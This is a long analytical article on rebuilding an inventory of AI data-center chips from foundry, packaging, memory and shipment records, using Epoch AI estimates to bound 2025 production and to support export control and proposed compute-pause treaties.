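# Reconstructing where AI chips went from fabrication, packaging and shipment records

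## What is an AI chip inventory, and which records could rebuild one?

An AI chip inventory records how many AI chips exist, who holds them and where they are. Here, AI chips are the processors that train and run AI models in data centers, including Nvidia's data center GPUs and Google's TPUs, but not the graphics cards in gaming computers or the processors in phones and cars. An inventory would be useful to officials who enforce export rules and to people who draft treaties to slow AI down, but no government has published one for the world. The closest public equivalent is a set of estimates from Epoch AI, a research organization that infers sales, owners and sites from company accounts, analysts' figures and satellite images.

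The firms that make the chips know much more. Each chip passes through only a few factories, and each factory has to track what it receives, what it ships and whom to bill. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) gives this concentration of suppliers as one reason governments can control computing hardware much more easily than data or algorithms. It also means that the records of a few companies should cover most of the chips that exist.

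### From wafer to data center

Nvidia, for example, designs its Blackwell GPUs, which have been on sale since late 2024, but owns no chip factory. The Taiwanese foundry TSMC, which Epoch AI estimates controls about 90% of the world's most advanced chip fabrication, prints the circuits on silicon wafers. Each wafer contains multiple logic dies, the pieces of silicon that do the computing. TSMC logs its wafer starts (how many wafers entered the line, for which customer and which design) and tests the dies. The share that passes is the yield. An investigator would need wafer counts for each design, not just a total, because phone and laptop chips are made on the same production lines, and the four largest AI chip designers took only about 12% of advanced logic output in 2025.

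High-bandwidth memory (HBM), a stack of memory chips that sits beside the logic die, comes almost entirely from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. Their delivery notes and invoices count stacks or gigabytes. Advanced packaging then combines the dies and memory. TSMC's version, CoWoS, joins them on a single base, or substrate, according to Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation*. Packaging lines process units in batches called lots, and the lot record holds the number of units that went in and the number that survived. Lot records are probably the most useful records in the whole chain. The same four designers used over 90% of the world's CoWoS capacity and, by value, of its HBM in 2025, so a packaging or memory record is nearly always about AI chips.

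The unit of count changes at this step, which confuses people. A Blackwell GPU holds two logic dies in one package. Epoch AI points out that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was counting dies when he said 6 million Blackwell GPUs had shipped outside China through October 2025. The number of packaged chips was 3 million. The GB200 adds to the confusion because it contains two GPUs and a separate general-purpose processor.

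After a final test, the chip goes onto a board and the board into a server. Nvidia's annual report of February 2026 lists server makers, system integrators and distributors among its direct customers, and describes its data center products as modules, subsystems or whole racks. Dell and Supermicro are among the assemblers. A 2023 article cited by Epoch AI put Nvidia's own ready-built H100 servers at 20% of its data center revenue, so most chips in that period seem to have left Nvidia as parts for other companies to assemble. With Blackwell, the usual product is a rack of 72 GPUs. Nvidia keeps its invoice to the assembler, and the assembler keeps its invoice to the next buyer. Nvidia's supply chain is still mainly in Asia, so a chip bound for an American data center normally crosses a customs border too, which adds export and import declarations and sometimes a licence. The last document is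 the owner's asset register, the accounting list of equipment with its purchase date and value.

In-house chips, which a company designs mainly for its own data centers, take a slightly different path. Google designs the broad architecture of the TPU, and the chip firm Broadcom does the physical design and places the manufacturing orders with TSMC, so a search of TSMC's order book for Google's name would miss most of Google's chips.

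These records also give different dates for the same chip. Epoch AI estimates that a logic die leaves fabrication about 16 weeks before the finished chip ships, and that packaging takes place about 8 weeks before. In its data center estimates, it allows another quarter between sale and use. A die finished in early January would then ship near the end of April and go into use around the end of July. To match chips shipped in 2025 with the wafers they came from, Epoch uses wafer output from roughly September 2024 to August 2025. Because output has grown so fast, comparing one calendar year's wafers with the same year's sales would make chips appear to be missing when none are.

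### The accounting identity

One line of arithmetic ties the records together:

*chips in existence = chips made − rejects − unsold stock − retired chips*

In an invented example, a foundry makes 1,000,000 dies for a two-die GPU and 80% of them pass, which is enough for 400,000 packages. If 95% of those pass, 380,000 chips are fit for sale. Subtracting 30,000 still in the seller's warehouse and 10,000 that owners have scrapped leaves 340,000. If the die yield is assumed to be 75% instead of 80%, the answer falls to 316,250, about 7% lower, even though nothing in the warehouse or the data center has changed. TSMC and its customers do not disclose yields, so an outsider who works forward from wafers carries this error into the final count.

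An investigator can apply the identity starting from wafers, packages or sales. Starting from wafers means estimating every subtraction. Counts of packages that passed their final test already exclude rejects, and sales counts also exclude unsold stock, leaving only retired chips to subtract. If the subtractions are right, the totals from all three starting points should agree. Comparing what went in with what came out and what remains is called a material balance. Any remaining gap is the unexplained difference, which comes from an error in someone's assumptions or from chips that left the record.

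The identity subtracts unsold stock to arrive at the number of chips in customers' hands. Those unsold chips still exist, so an inventory for a treaty would need to add them back on a separate line under the seller's name. The amounts can be large. In early 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to export the H20, a chip designed to satisfy earlier export rules for China, and Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge, according to The Energy Mag's *Nvidia Revenue Tops $216B as Blackwell Ramp Lifts Data Center Sales* (2026). It is hard to tell from the accounts how many finished chips that sum covered. Nvidia's inventory also includes raw materials and partly built units, and Epoch AI has to assume a split for the partly built ones, with half being bare logic dies and half already packaged with memory.

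Retirement is the least reliable term in an inventory estimate. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a running database of shipments, does not model it, on the grounds that sales have grown so fast that old chips make up little of the total. This is reasonable for a measure of world capacity, but for an inventory, cumulative sales are only an upper limit on the number of sold chips that still work.

None of this shows where the chips are. The identity gives only a worldwide total, and tracing chips to a building requires an unbroken chain of transfers, each with a document showing who handed over what to whom. Even the first transfer is ambiguous. Chip vendors book revenue when they deliver to their immediate customer, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, the companion database on who holds the chips, warns that this customer may be a server assembler. A chip can therefore count as sold while it is still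 in a factory, waiting to be installed in a rack.

### H100-equivalents

Adding a TPU to an Nvidia GPU requires a common measure. The usual one is the H100-equivalent, the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. Epoch's formula is:

*H100-equivalents = number of chips × (peak 8-bit operations per second of the chip ÷ 1.979 × 10¹⁵)*

The divisor is the H100's rating for arithmetic on 8-bit numbers, a format now common in both training and running AI models. Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many of these operations per second, so a million TPUv7s count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. A total of one million H100-equivalents could therefore represent a million H100s or about 435,000 TPUv7s.

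That last conversion is the main problem for an inventory, because an inspector in a data hall counts chips and cannot tell from a figure in H100-equivalents how many to expect. The measure also leaves out memory, which matters a great deal for running large models. The H200 differs from the H100 mainly in having 141 gigabytes of memory instead of 80, yet the two count as about equal. Also left out is the wiring between chips, which determines whether they can work together on one training run. Epoch AI calls the measure an imperfect proxy because it is based on specifications, and real performance can differ from them. Nvidia's data sheets also usually print a rating twice as high, which applies only when the chip can skip zeros in the data. For the H100, the printed number is 3.958 × 10¹⁵. Anyone who uses the printed figure for one chip and the halved figure for another will be off by a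 factor of two. A sound inventory would keep the count by model and convert only for the totals.

### How many, whose, where, and used by whom

Public discussion tends to conflate four questions. The data center at Abilene, Texas, part of OpenAI's Stargate project, shows why they need separate answers. Epoch AI estimates its capacity at about 1.02 million H100-equivalents. Oracle owns the hardware and OpenAI uses it, so the same chips would be listed under Oracle in a table of owners and under OpenAI in a table of users.

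Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put cumulative world capacity at more than 15 million H100-equivalents in January 2026. Epoch AI also finds that five hyperscalers (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the total at the end of 2025, up from 63% early in 2024.

Much less is known about where the chips are. The 96 sites in Epoch AI's data center database covered an estimated 46% of deployed capacity on December 3, 2026, and Epoch AI puts a 90% probability on the true share being between 30% and 79%. Most of the listed sites are in the United States, and sites under about 100 megawatts are easy to miss.

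Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI was using about 1.74 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 and Anthropic about 1.19 million, though both companies rent most of their hardware and own very little. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) places about three-quarters of AI supercomputer performance in the United States and 15% in China, but cautions that a machine's location does not establish who uses it, because users can rent machines in other countries.

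Supply-chain records help with some of these questions much more than others. Wafer and packaging logs help establish the number of chips but reveal almost nothing about their ownership, location or use. Invoices can help identify owners, while shipping papers and asset registers can help locate the chips. Use depends on cloud contracts, which no foundry or server maker sees, and Epoch AI notes that the arrangement for any given site is often secret. Fabrication, packaging and shipment records could therefore in principle support an inventory of chips, holders and sites, but not show whose models the chips are running.

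### Why a baseline, and why new chips are not enough

One motive for an inventory is to be able to halt large-scale AI computing. In *A Year in Review of Decentralized Accelerationism and Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum who is generally wary of central control, asked what regulation he would support if AI risk were very high and the time left as short as five years. His first answer was legal liability. He would support a global "soft pause" button on industrial-scale hardware only if he were convinced that something more "muscular" was necessary, as quoted by Bitcoinist. The aim would be the ability to "reduce worldwide available compute by ~90-99% for 1-2 years", according to Windows Central's *Vitalik Buterin proposes a "global soft pause button"*. He mentioned that others had explored registering hardware and verifying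 its location, but he preferred a trusted component in each machine that would need new signatures from international bodies every week. In December 2025 he repeated the 90% to 99% figure in response to Senator Bernie Sanders's call for a moratorium on data centers, as Stocktwits' *Vitalik Buterin Pushes Back On Bernie Sanders' Call To Pause AI* reported.

Those percentages are hard to reach. An authority that has found 46% of the world's capacity can cut world compute by at most 46%, by switching off all of it. Even the top of Epoch's interval, 79%, is below the smallest cut Buterin considered. A government with access to company records should do better than Epoch can, but it too can reach its target only if the unlisted share is smaller than the share allowed to keep running.

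Proposed AI treaties would also need a chip inventory. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) made traceability one of three parts of their "Compute Pause Button", and *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) lists chip location first among the technical capabilities a halt might require. The draft agreement in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would have states locate existing chips and track new ones. Less drastic agreements also depend on checking what the other side has. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) concluded, on deliberately pessimistic assumptions, that many such agreements could be verified without speculative new technology.

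Among the reasons to build an AI chip inventory, export control is the one already backed by law. Licensing officers want to detect diversion, the movement of chips to a place or owner other than the one on record, and they can do so only if they have a record of where the chips should be. Epoch's estimate of Chinese holdings excludes smuggled chips, so the public baseline is least complete for the chips that enforcement most needs to track.

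Starting a registry today and recording every new chip as it leaves the factory would be simpler than reconstructing an inventory, but the registry would take years to cover nearly all of the world's stock. If Anyone Builds It, the website of a 2025 book that calls for a halt to superintelligence, makes a good case that such a registry is feasible, because perhaps two or three plants can make the logic dies for most AI chips, and the chips' large HBM capacity makes them easy to tell from others. Growth would also help, since each year's output is much larger than the output of a few years before. If the world's stock doubled every year and no chips were retired, the registry would cover half the stock after one year, three-quarters after two, and 90% after about three years and four months, but it would reach 99% only after more than six and a half years. Retirement would shorten this somewhat,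 as Epoch AI puts a typical chip's life at three to six years.

In the meantime, the unregistered chips still matter. Epoch AI estimates that a million H100-equivalents, under 7% of what existed in January 2026, could carry dozens of GPT-4-scale training runs at once. A halt could also stop the growth that the registry relies on. *If Anyone Builds It* considers a ban on all new AI chips as a fallback if monitoring production proves infeasible. Under such a ban, the registry would gain no new entries, and any chips it had missed on the first day would stay unregistered until they wore out.

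## How many chips could the world's packaging, memory and wafer output have made?

In 2025 the world's CoWoS packaging lines could have packaged about 10 million chips the size of Nvidia's B200, a Blackwell GPU. The high-bandwidth memory (HBM) sold that year was enough for about 11 million such chips, and the advanced logic wafers were enough for about 40 million. These upper limits are calculated from Epoch AI's 2026 component model, which covers Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon chips for each quarter of 2024 and 2025.

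Epoch uses this model to test its estimates of chips sold, not to derive them. It adds the chips that Nvidia and AMD had made but not yet sold, works out how much wafer, packaging and memory supply all those chips needed, and compares that with what the world produced. If the chips needed more packaging than existed, either the estimate is too high or the supply figure is too low. The test is weaker in the other direction, because leftover packaging could mean that Epoch missed some chips or that packaging lines stood idle.

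### World supply of each component

The wafer figure starts from TSMC's accounts. TSMC reports its revenue from each process node, a generation of manufacturing technology with a name in nanometers (nm), and the leading AI chips all use the 3 nm and 5 nm families. Epoch's formula is:

*wafers made worldwide = TSMC's revenue from the node ÷ price per wafer ÷ TSMC's share of world capacity*

In the last quarter of 2025, TSMC earned $8.01 billion from 3 nm wafers. At Epoch's median price of $20,000 per wafer, that is about 400,000 wafers. Assuming TSMC has 90% of world capacity, this implies about 445,000 worldwide. Repeating the calculation for both process families and all four quarters gives 3.83 million wafers for the year. The main uncertainty is the price, which TSMC keeps secret. Epoch puts it between $17,000 and $22,000, so the fourth-quarter revenue could represent 364,000 to 471,000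 TSMC wafers.

For packaging, Epoch has no revenue figure to start from. TSMC packages these chips on CoWoS wafers, which are different from logic wafers. Each is a round carrier, 300 mm across, on which TSMC mounts the dies and memory for a dozen or more chips before cutting them apart. TSMC does not publish how many of these wafers it can process, so Epoch takes analysts' figures for the end of each year and draws a straight line between them. Most of the figures appear in Nenni's *CoWoS Capacity Set to Skyrocket by 2026*, a post on the industry forum SemiWiki, which gives 35,000 to 40,000 wafers a month for 2024 and 65,000 to 75,000 for 2025. The 2025 range was a forecast, but it seems to have held up. Eastmoney's *消息称台积电CoWoS 2027年月产能目标至少20万片* (2026), a repost of a Taiwanese trade report, cites equipment makers who put 2025 capacity at 70,000 a month.

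Epoch measures HBM in dollars, because the memory makers disclose revenue more often than stacks or gigabytes:

*world HBM market = one supplier's HBM revenue ÷ that supplier's market share*

If a supplier with 20% of the market earned $2 billion in a quarter, the whole market was $10 billion. If its share was actually 21%, the market was $9.5 billion, so an error of one percentage point changes the estimate by about 5%. Epoch takes the shares from the research firm Counterpoint and the revenue mainly from SK Hynix and Micron. Its four quarters for 2025 add up to $35.1 billion, in line with Micron's figure of $35 billion. But Micron's figures also vary. TechRadar's *Micron wants a bigger slice of the $100 billion HBM market* quoted its chief executive putting the 2024 market at $16 billion, while Epoch uses $18 billion for that year.

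### What one chip uses up

On the demand side there are three formulas:

*logic wafers = chips ÷ (chips' worth of dies per wafer × die yield × packaging yield)*

*CoWoS wafers = chips ÷ (packages per wafer × packaging yield)*

*HBM in dollars = chips × gigabytes per chip × price per gigabyte ÷ packaging yield*

Packaging yield appears in all three because a failed package wastes the dies and memory inside it. A line that loses 10% of its packages also loses 10% of the dies and HBM stacks it uses.

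The B200 is a good example because Epoch AI has published most of the inputs in a separate cost estimate. The chip has two logic dies of about 800 mm² each and 192 gigabytes of HBM, which costs $14 to $17 a gigabyte. Epoch puts the die yield between 40% and 70%, most likely 60%, and the packaging yield between 65% and 95%. TechInsights' *NVIDIA Blackwell B200 High Performance Interconnect and Packaging Analysis* (2025) confirms the physical layout. The chip it describes, which the firm removed from a Supermicro server, has two dies close to the largest size that chipmaking machines can print and eight HBM stacks from SK Hynix.

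To find the dies per wafer, divide the wafer's usable area by the die's area and subtract the incomplete dies around the rim. The usual approximation, for a usable diameter *d* and a die area *A*, is:

*dies per wafer ≈ πd²/4A − πd/√(2A)*

With a 3 mm margin around the edge, *d* is 294 mm, and the formula gives 85 − 23 = 62 dies. At a 60% yield, about 37 are good, enough for 18 or 19 chips before packaging losses.

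Epoch calculates how many packages fit on a CoWoS wafer by adding up the areas of the chip's dies and HBM stacks (11 mm by 11 mm each) and counting how many rectangles of that total area fit on the wafer. For the B200, the components alone cover 2,568 mm². A square 54 mm on a side holds them with small gaps, and 17 of these squares fit inside the 294 mm circle. At a packaging yield of 90%, that gives 15.3 good chips per wafer. Epoch also prices a wafer of CoWoS-L, the variant used for Blackwell, at $17,000, and Epoch AI's *NVIDIA's B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half* puts the packaging cost of one B200 at $1,100. Dividing the wafer price by the packaging cost gives 15.5 good packages per wafer, close to the estimate from area.

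On these assumptions, with HBM at $15 a gigabyte, a million B200s require about 60,000 logic wafers, 65,000 CoWoS wafers and $3.2 billion of HBM.

Epoch then estimates which quarter's supply each chip drew on. It counts a logic wafer when TSMC completes it, about 10 weeks before the finished chip ships, and counts packaging and memory when the chip enters the packaging line, about 8 weeks before it ships. A quarter has 13 weeks, so 10/13 of the logic demand falls in the quarter before the sale and 3/13 in the quarter of the sale. For packaging and memory, Epoch rounds the split to two-thirds and one-third. For example, it projected that Amazon would ship 390,000 Trainium chips in the first quarter of 2026, so 260,000 count against packaging capacity in the fourth quarter of 2025.

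These lags are uncertain. Epoch AI's FAQ for the model gives 12 weeks for logic, but the Epoch AI analysis that put the four designers at 12% of logic output and over 90% of CoWoS used 16 weeks. That analysis compared 2025's chips with packaging supply from an earlier window, 580,000 to 625,000 wafers. Capacity was growing fast, so supply was smaller in the earlier window, which probably explains part of the higher share.

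### The packaging sum for 2025

Using the midpoint of each range, we estimate that CoWoS capacity rose from 37,500 wafers a month at the end of 2024 to 70,000 at the end of 2025, or by about 2,700 each month. If growth was steady, capacity was 38,900 wafers a month in mid-January and 68,600 in mid-December, and the total for the twelve months was 645,000 wafers. The table shows each quarter's capacity and the share of it that Epoch AI estimates the four designers used.

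| 2025 | CoWoS capacity (wafers) | Used by the four designers | Left over (wafers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| January–March | 124,700 | 99% | 1,200 |
| April–June | 149,100 | 83% | 25,300 |
| July–September | 173,400 | 86% | 24,300 |
| October–December | 197,800 | 84% | 31,600 |
| Year | 645,000 | 87% | 82,400 |

At 15.3 good packages per wafer, the year's full capacity could have made 9.9 million B200-sized chips, and the leftover 82,400 wafers about 1.26 million. The totals would be higher for smaller chips, since more of them fit on a wafer.

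Those 1.26 million chips would also have needed memory. The four designers used about 90% of the HBM market by value, leaving about $3.5 billion of memory, enough for 1.1 million B200s. Memory is therefore the tighter limit, and if Epoch's central figures are right, roughly 1.1 million more B200-class chips could have been made in 2025 at most. In Epoch AI's sales data, each B200 equals about 2.5 H100-equivalents, so the additional chips would come to around 2.8 million H100-equivalents, compared with Epoch's estimate of a little over 15 million for all chips sold up to January 2026.

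Even that overstates the room for hidden production, because other known companies used much of the leftover. Meta, Microsoft and Tesla design AI chips that Epoch does not track, and Chinese firms bought HBM too. Some of the packaging capacity was probably idle while new lines started up. In the last quarter of 2025, the leftover packaging could have handled about 480,000 B200s, but the four designers had taken 97% of the HBM, leaving enough for only about 105,000. To use the rest of that packaging, a secret producer would have had to buy memory early in the year and store it.

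The leftover is also a small difference between two large and uncertain numbers. If the four designers' use is held at about 563,000 wafers, the low end of the analysts' ranges for the year's capacity, 600,000 wafers, leaves room for fewer than 600,000 extra chips. The high end, 690,000 wafers, leaves room for more than 1.9 million. The range in the capacity figures alone can therefore change the answer by a factor of three.

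Epoch AI accounts for these uncertainties by running the calculation 10,000 times, each time drawing every uncertain input at random from its range. The four designers needed more CoWoS than existed in almost none of the 2025 runs, and more HBM than existed in about 5%. Epoch concludes that the annual leftovers are probably real, but warns against reading much into single quarters. One exception is late 2024, when the unattributed share of HBM jumped to more than a third of supply because Chinese companies were reportedly stockpiling memory ahead of new US export controls.

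For an inventory, the most useful result is probably the limit on how far Epoch can have undercounted. If the four designers used 90% of the world's HBM, their true output in 2025 was at most about 11% above Epoch's estimate, assuming the same mix of chips, because there was no memory for more. The model is less useful for detecting overcounting. If true output were 20% below Epoch's estimate, more packaging and memory would be unaccounted for. The main evidence against a figure that low is suppliers' repeated statements that their lines were sold out.

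### Why wafers barely narrow the count

The four designers took only about 10% of the world's advanced logic wafers in 2025. Epoch AI thinks Apple alone probably used more 3 nm wafers than all four together. The next table shows how many B200s the entire 2025 supply of each component would have been enough for. The last row covers only the 5 nm family, which includes the B200's process.

| Component | World supply in 2025 | Needed for a million B200s | Most B200s possible |
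|---|---|---|---|
| CoWoS packaging | 645,000 wafers | 65,000 wafers | 9.9 million |
| HBM | $35.1 billion | $3.2 billion | 11 million |
| Logic, 5 nm family | 2.41 million wafers | 60,000 wafers | 40 million |

Even with Epoch's worst yields for both dies and packages, the 5 nm wafers would have been enough for 19 million B200s, a ceiling so high that it rules out almost nothing. It is also hard to estimate AI chip output by subtracting phone and laptop chips from total wafer output, because a 10% error in the total is as large as everything the four AI designers used. By contrast, a 10% error in the CoWoS total moves the packaging ceiling by 10%, which is tolerable.

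During 2025, memory replaced packaging as the tighter limit on AI chip production. In the winter of 2024–25 the four designers used 98% to 99% of CoWoS capacity, and less than 70% of the HBM through 2024. A year later they were using 84% of the packaging and nearly all of the memory. The main cause was Nvidia's B300, which carries 288 gigabytes of HBM, up from 192 in its predecessor, the B200. At the same price per gigabyte, the 2025 HBM supply would have been enough for only 7.3 million B300s, well below the number of similar packages that the CoWoS lines could handle. Epoch estimates that Nvidia's HBM use rose from about $8.4 billion in 2024 to $24.3 billion in 2025. An investigator who relied on packaging records alone would have had a tight upper limit on chip production in early 2025 and a looser one by December.

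### How other estimates compare

Epoch AI's figures for TSMC's 3 nm wafer shipments are 4% to 13% higher than those of the research firm SemiAnalysis in every quarter of 2025. Epoch suspects the gap arises because it assumes a fixed price of $20,000 per wafer. If some customers paid more, the same revenue would mean fewer wafers. For the reasons above, the difference hardly affects the chip count.

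Packaging estimates agree more closely where the customer is easy to identify. For Nvidia in 2024, Epoch estimates 187,000 CoWoS wafers and the bank JP Morgan 192,000. For AMD in 2025, the figures are 55,000 and 52,000. The estimates differ most for Google, where JP Morgan has 70,000 wafers in 2024 and 96,000 in 2025, and Epoch has 51,000 and 81,000. But JP Morgan lists these wafers under Broadcom, the design partner that orders Google's chips, and Broadcom may also have ordered chips for Meta in those years. Global Semi Research estimates about 80,000 wafers for Google in 2025, nearly the same as Epoch.

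TrendForce, a Taiwanese research firm, puts the four designers' shares of HBM by value in 2025 at 68%, 10%, 9% and 8%. Epoch's figures are 69%, 7%, 8% and 6%. The individual shares differ by at most three percentage points, but they add up to 95% for TrendForce and 90% for Epoch. The remainder, which is the part that matters for finding missing chips, is therefore 5% on TrendForce's figures and 10% on Epoch's.

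It is hard to know how independent these checks are. Epoch compares its shares for Google and AMD with SemiWiki's, but it calculated those shares by dividing by SemiWiki's capacity figures. JP Morgan does not publish its method. Analysts talk to the same suppliers and read each other's notes, so several could repeat one mistaken figure. The comparisons make a gross error in the totals unlikely, but they cannot confirm the totals to within 10%.

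### What lot records would settle

Capacity is the number of wafers a line could process, and public sources contain little about how many it actually processed. CoWoS capacity is also not all interchangeable. Nvidia's older Hopper chips, Google's TPUs and AMD's GPUs use CoWoS-S, which joins the parts on a single sheet of silicon, while Blackwell uses CoWoS-L, which connects them through small silicon bridges. According to industry reports that Epoch cites, stocks of CoWoS-S built up in mid-2025 while CoWoS-L was still in short supply. So some of the leftover wafers in the table were probably CoWoS-S and could not have become B200s.

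Yield is also secret. Across Epoch's range of 65% to 95%, a B200 wafer with 17 places produces 11 to 16 chips, which puts the ceiling for 2025 between 7.1 million and 10.4 million. Yield is probably near the top of that range by now. Chen (2026), in *TSMC CoWoS yields top 98% as capacity expands*, reported in May that yields had passed 98%. But an inventory also has to cover chips made in 2024 and 2025, when Blackwell packaging was new and yields were lower.

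TSMC's lot records would replace most of these assumptions with counts. An investigator with the records for each design would not need to estimate packages per wafer, yield or wafer price. The lot dates would also show the lag, for which Epoch has variously used 10, 12 and 16 weeks.

Memory makers' delivery records would then provide a check on TSMC's. Every B200 has eight HBM stacks, so the number of stacks delivered should equal eight times the number of packages started, plus whatever is still in storage. In an invented example, memory makers deliver 8 million stacks for the B200, and the packaging line reports 900,000 good packages, 60,000 failed ones and 200,000 stacks in storage. The packages account for 7.68 million stacks, so after subtracting those in storage, 120,000 are unexplained, enough for 15,000 chips. These might have been damaged in handling. But hiding 15,000 real chips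 would require matching false entries at a memory maker and a packaging firm, which are separate companies and usually in different countries.

Public data are far coarser than that. Epoch measures HBM in dollars. The HBM in 15,000 B200s is worth about $43 million, roughly 0.1% of the 2025 HBM market.

### Capacity and memory in 2026

TSMC has expanded packaging faster than analysts expected. In December 2024, TrendForce's *TSMC Ramps up CoWoS Capacity across Taiwan* (2024) relayed a forecast of 90,000 wafers a month for the end of 2026, and Epoch's model uses 90,000 to 110,000 for that date. More recent reports give higher figures. In March, Zeng (2026), an analyst at the research firm IDC, put TSMC's target at 125,000. A June report from TrendForce (2026) gave 120,000 to 140,000, and AsiaAI.FYI's *TSMC's CoWoS Shortage* (2026) gave 130,000 in September.

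A straight-line rise from 70,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 130,000 at the end of 2026 gives about 1.2 million wafers for the year. If the end-of-2026 figure is instead 100,000, the middle of Epoch's older range, the total is 1.02 million. The difference is enough for about 2.75 million B200-sized chips, more than twice the 2025 leftover. Extending the model to 2026 won't give meaningful results until the end-of-2026 figure is updated.

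TrendForce reported in May 2026 that TSMC expected its CoWoS capacity to grow by more than 80% a year from 2022 to 2027, or roughly nineteenfold overall, but we can't calculate capacity from a growth rate without a starting figure. Equipment makers may be a better source. Chen (2026) noted in *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027* that packaging machines take at least seven to nine months to deliver. The suppliers' order books should therefore show the coming year's capacity well in advance, and their delivery records would show whether an undeclared packaging line existed.

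CoWoS was still scarce in the autumn. In October, Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase* described a possible rise that TSMC had not confirmed. If the price did rise by 20%, dividing packaging revenue by last year's price would overstate output by 20%.

Logic wafers have become scarce too. In *AI Competition Turns into a Supply Chain Arms Race* (2026), TrendForce called 3 nm capacity scarce in April. Chen (2026), in *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight*, found that 3 nm, 2 nm and CoWoS capacity were all short in September and that Amazon's chip unit was gaining 3 nm capacity. This weakens the claim that wafers do not limit AI chip production, though a wafer total that includes phone and laptop chips is still a poor guide to the number of AI chips.

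The HBM market is growing at a similar pace. Futurum Group's *Micron Q3 FY 2026* reports that Micron now expects the market to pass $100 billion in 2027, a year earlier than it had forecast. Steady growth from $35 billion in 2025 would bring the market to around $59 billion in 2026. Converting revenue into a number of chips is harder for 2026 than for 2025, because each supplier's revenue has to be split between two generations of HBM that sell at different prices. Wang (2026), in *Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron face HBM4 race*, expected the market to move from HBM3E to the next generation, HBM4, in the second half of 2026. The suppliers have disclosed only parts of the revenue split. For example, Herald Business' *World's third-largest memory chip maker reports fiscal Q3 2026 earnings* reports that Samsung projected it would sell $10 billion of HBM4 by the end of the year.

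Market shares are also moving quickly. Samsung's rose by 12 percentage points in the second quarter of 2026, to 33%, according to Counterpoint figures reported in *Samsung strengthens its position in the HBM market in Q2 2026* (Shaik, 2026). EconoTimes' *Samsung Narrows SK hynix's HBM Revenue Lead as Share Reaches 33%* lists SK Hynix at 50% and Micron at 18%, and notes that the three shares total 101%. This is presumably due to rounding, but because the formula divides by these shares, using 17.5% instead of 18.5% for Micron raises the estimated world market by almost 6%.

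### Packaging outside TSMC

TSMC's records would no longer be enough on their own. TrendForce's June report counted 50,000 to 60,000 wafers a month of new capacity at packaging subcontractors on top of TSMC's own, for an industry total approaching 200,000. If all the subcontractors' capacity were separate from TSMC's production, an investigator with access only to TSMC's records would miss more than a quarter of the world's capacity. DIGITIMES, a Taiwanese trade publication, had earlier made a similar forecast that 28% of 2026 capacity would be "CoWoS-like", with the American firm Amkor and China's SJ Semiconductor among those expanding.

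Some of the subcontractors' work, though, is on chips that TSMC has already handled. CoWoS stands for "chip on wafer on substrate", and one company can mount the chip on the wafer while another attaches it to the substrate. The Taiwanese packaging firm ASE has seen growing demand for the substrate step and for wafer testing as TSMC sends more work out, according to TrendForce. A chip that goes through TSMC for the first step and ASE for the second appears in both firms' records, so adding their totals would count it twice. ASE's subsidiary SPIL has licensed CoWoS-S and has the equipment to package an H100 or H200, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia shifts to CoWoS-L packaging for Blackwell GPU production ramp-up*. Chips packaged there could be missing from TSMC's packaging records, though TSMC would still have a record of their logic dies. To combine the companies' records correctly, an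 investigator would have to match lot numbers between them.

An investigator can't count Intel-packaged chips by CoWoS wafers, because Intel's EMIB technology sets small silicon bridges directly into the package substrate. EMIB is attractive partly because large rectangular packages waste much of a round wafer. *EMIB-T Roadmap, Custom HBM, HBM4 Packaging Challenges* (Ahmad, DC and colleagues, 2026) describes round interposers, the silicon layer under the dies, as a constraint on both package size and wafer use. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, called CoWoS capacity "extremely tight" when asked about EMIB (Wang, 2026, *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion*). To count Intel-packaged chips, an investigator would need Intel's lot records or its substrate purchases. HBM deliveries would still work as a check, since a chip with HBM needs the same stacks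 whoever packages it.

Changes in chip design also affect the count. Nvidia's planned Rubin Ultra was to have four dies on one interposer, but Counterpoint Research's *Foundry Monthly Intelligence Report April 2026* (2026) describes a change to two dies per interposer, with the pieces joined afterwards. One finished chip would then appear as two entries in the packaging log. General-purpose processors are also starting to use CoWoS. *TSMC packaging shift could boost AMD CoWoS share and trim Nvidia's allocation* (Yang, 2026) reports that Morgan Stanley expects these processors to raise AMD's share of CoWoS capacity in 2027. An investigator could fairly safely assume that a CoWoS package made in 2025 was an AI chip, but will have to check the part number by 2027.

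## How many chips did Nvidia and AMD sell?

By October 2025 Nvidia had shipped about 4 million Hopper chips (the generation of the H100 and H200) and 3 million Blackwells outside China, according to figures Jensen Huang gave late that year. Chip companies seldom publish counts like these, so for most quarters outsiders have to estimate the number of chips from revenue. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how to do this for Nvidia and AMD, and compares the Nvidia result with Huang's figures.

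### From revenue to chips

Epoch calculates the sales of each Nvidia model separately:

*chips sold = compute revenue × hardware share × the model's share ÷ average price*

Nvidia divides its data center revenue into networking (the cables and switches that connect chips) and compute (GPUs, general-purpose processors and related products). Compute has made up 80% to 85% of the total in recent years. Software and cloud rental made up about $2 billion of the roughly $100 billion in compute revenue in 2024, so Epoch counts 95% to 99% of compute revenue as hardware.

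Nvidia doesn't regularly break down its sales by model, but its executives give partial figures on earnings calls. For example, they said that Blackwell brought in $11 billion in the quarter ending in January 2025 and nearly 70% of data center compute revenue the next quarter. Epoch fills the gaps with its own estimates. It also groups similar models, such as the H100 and H200, and leaves out the L40, a cheaper data center chip about which little is known.

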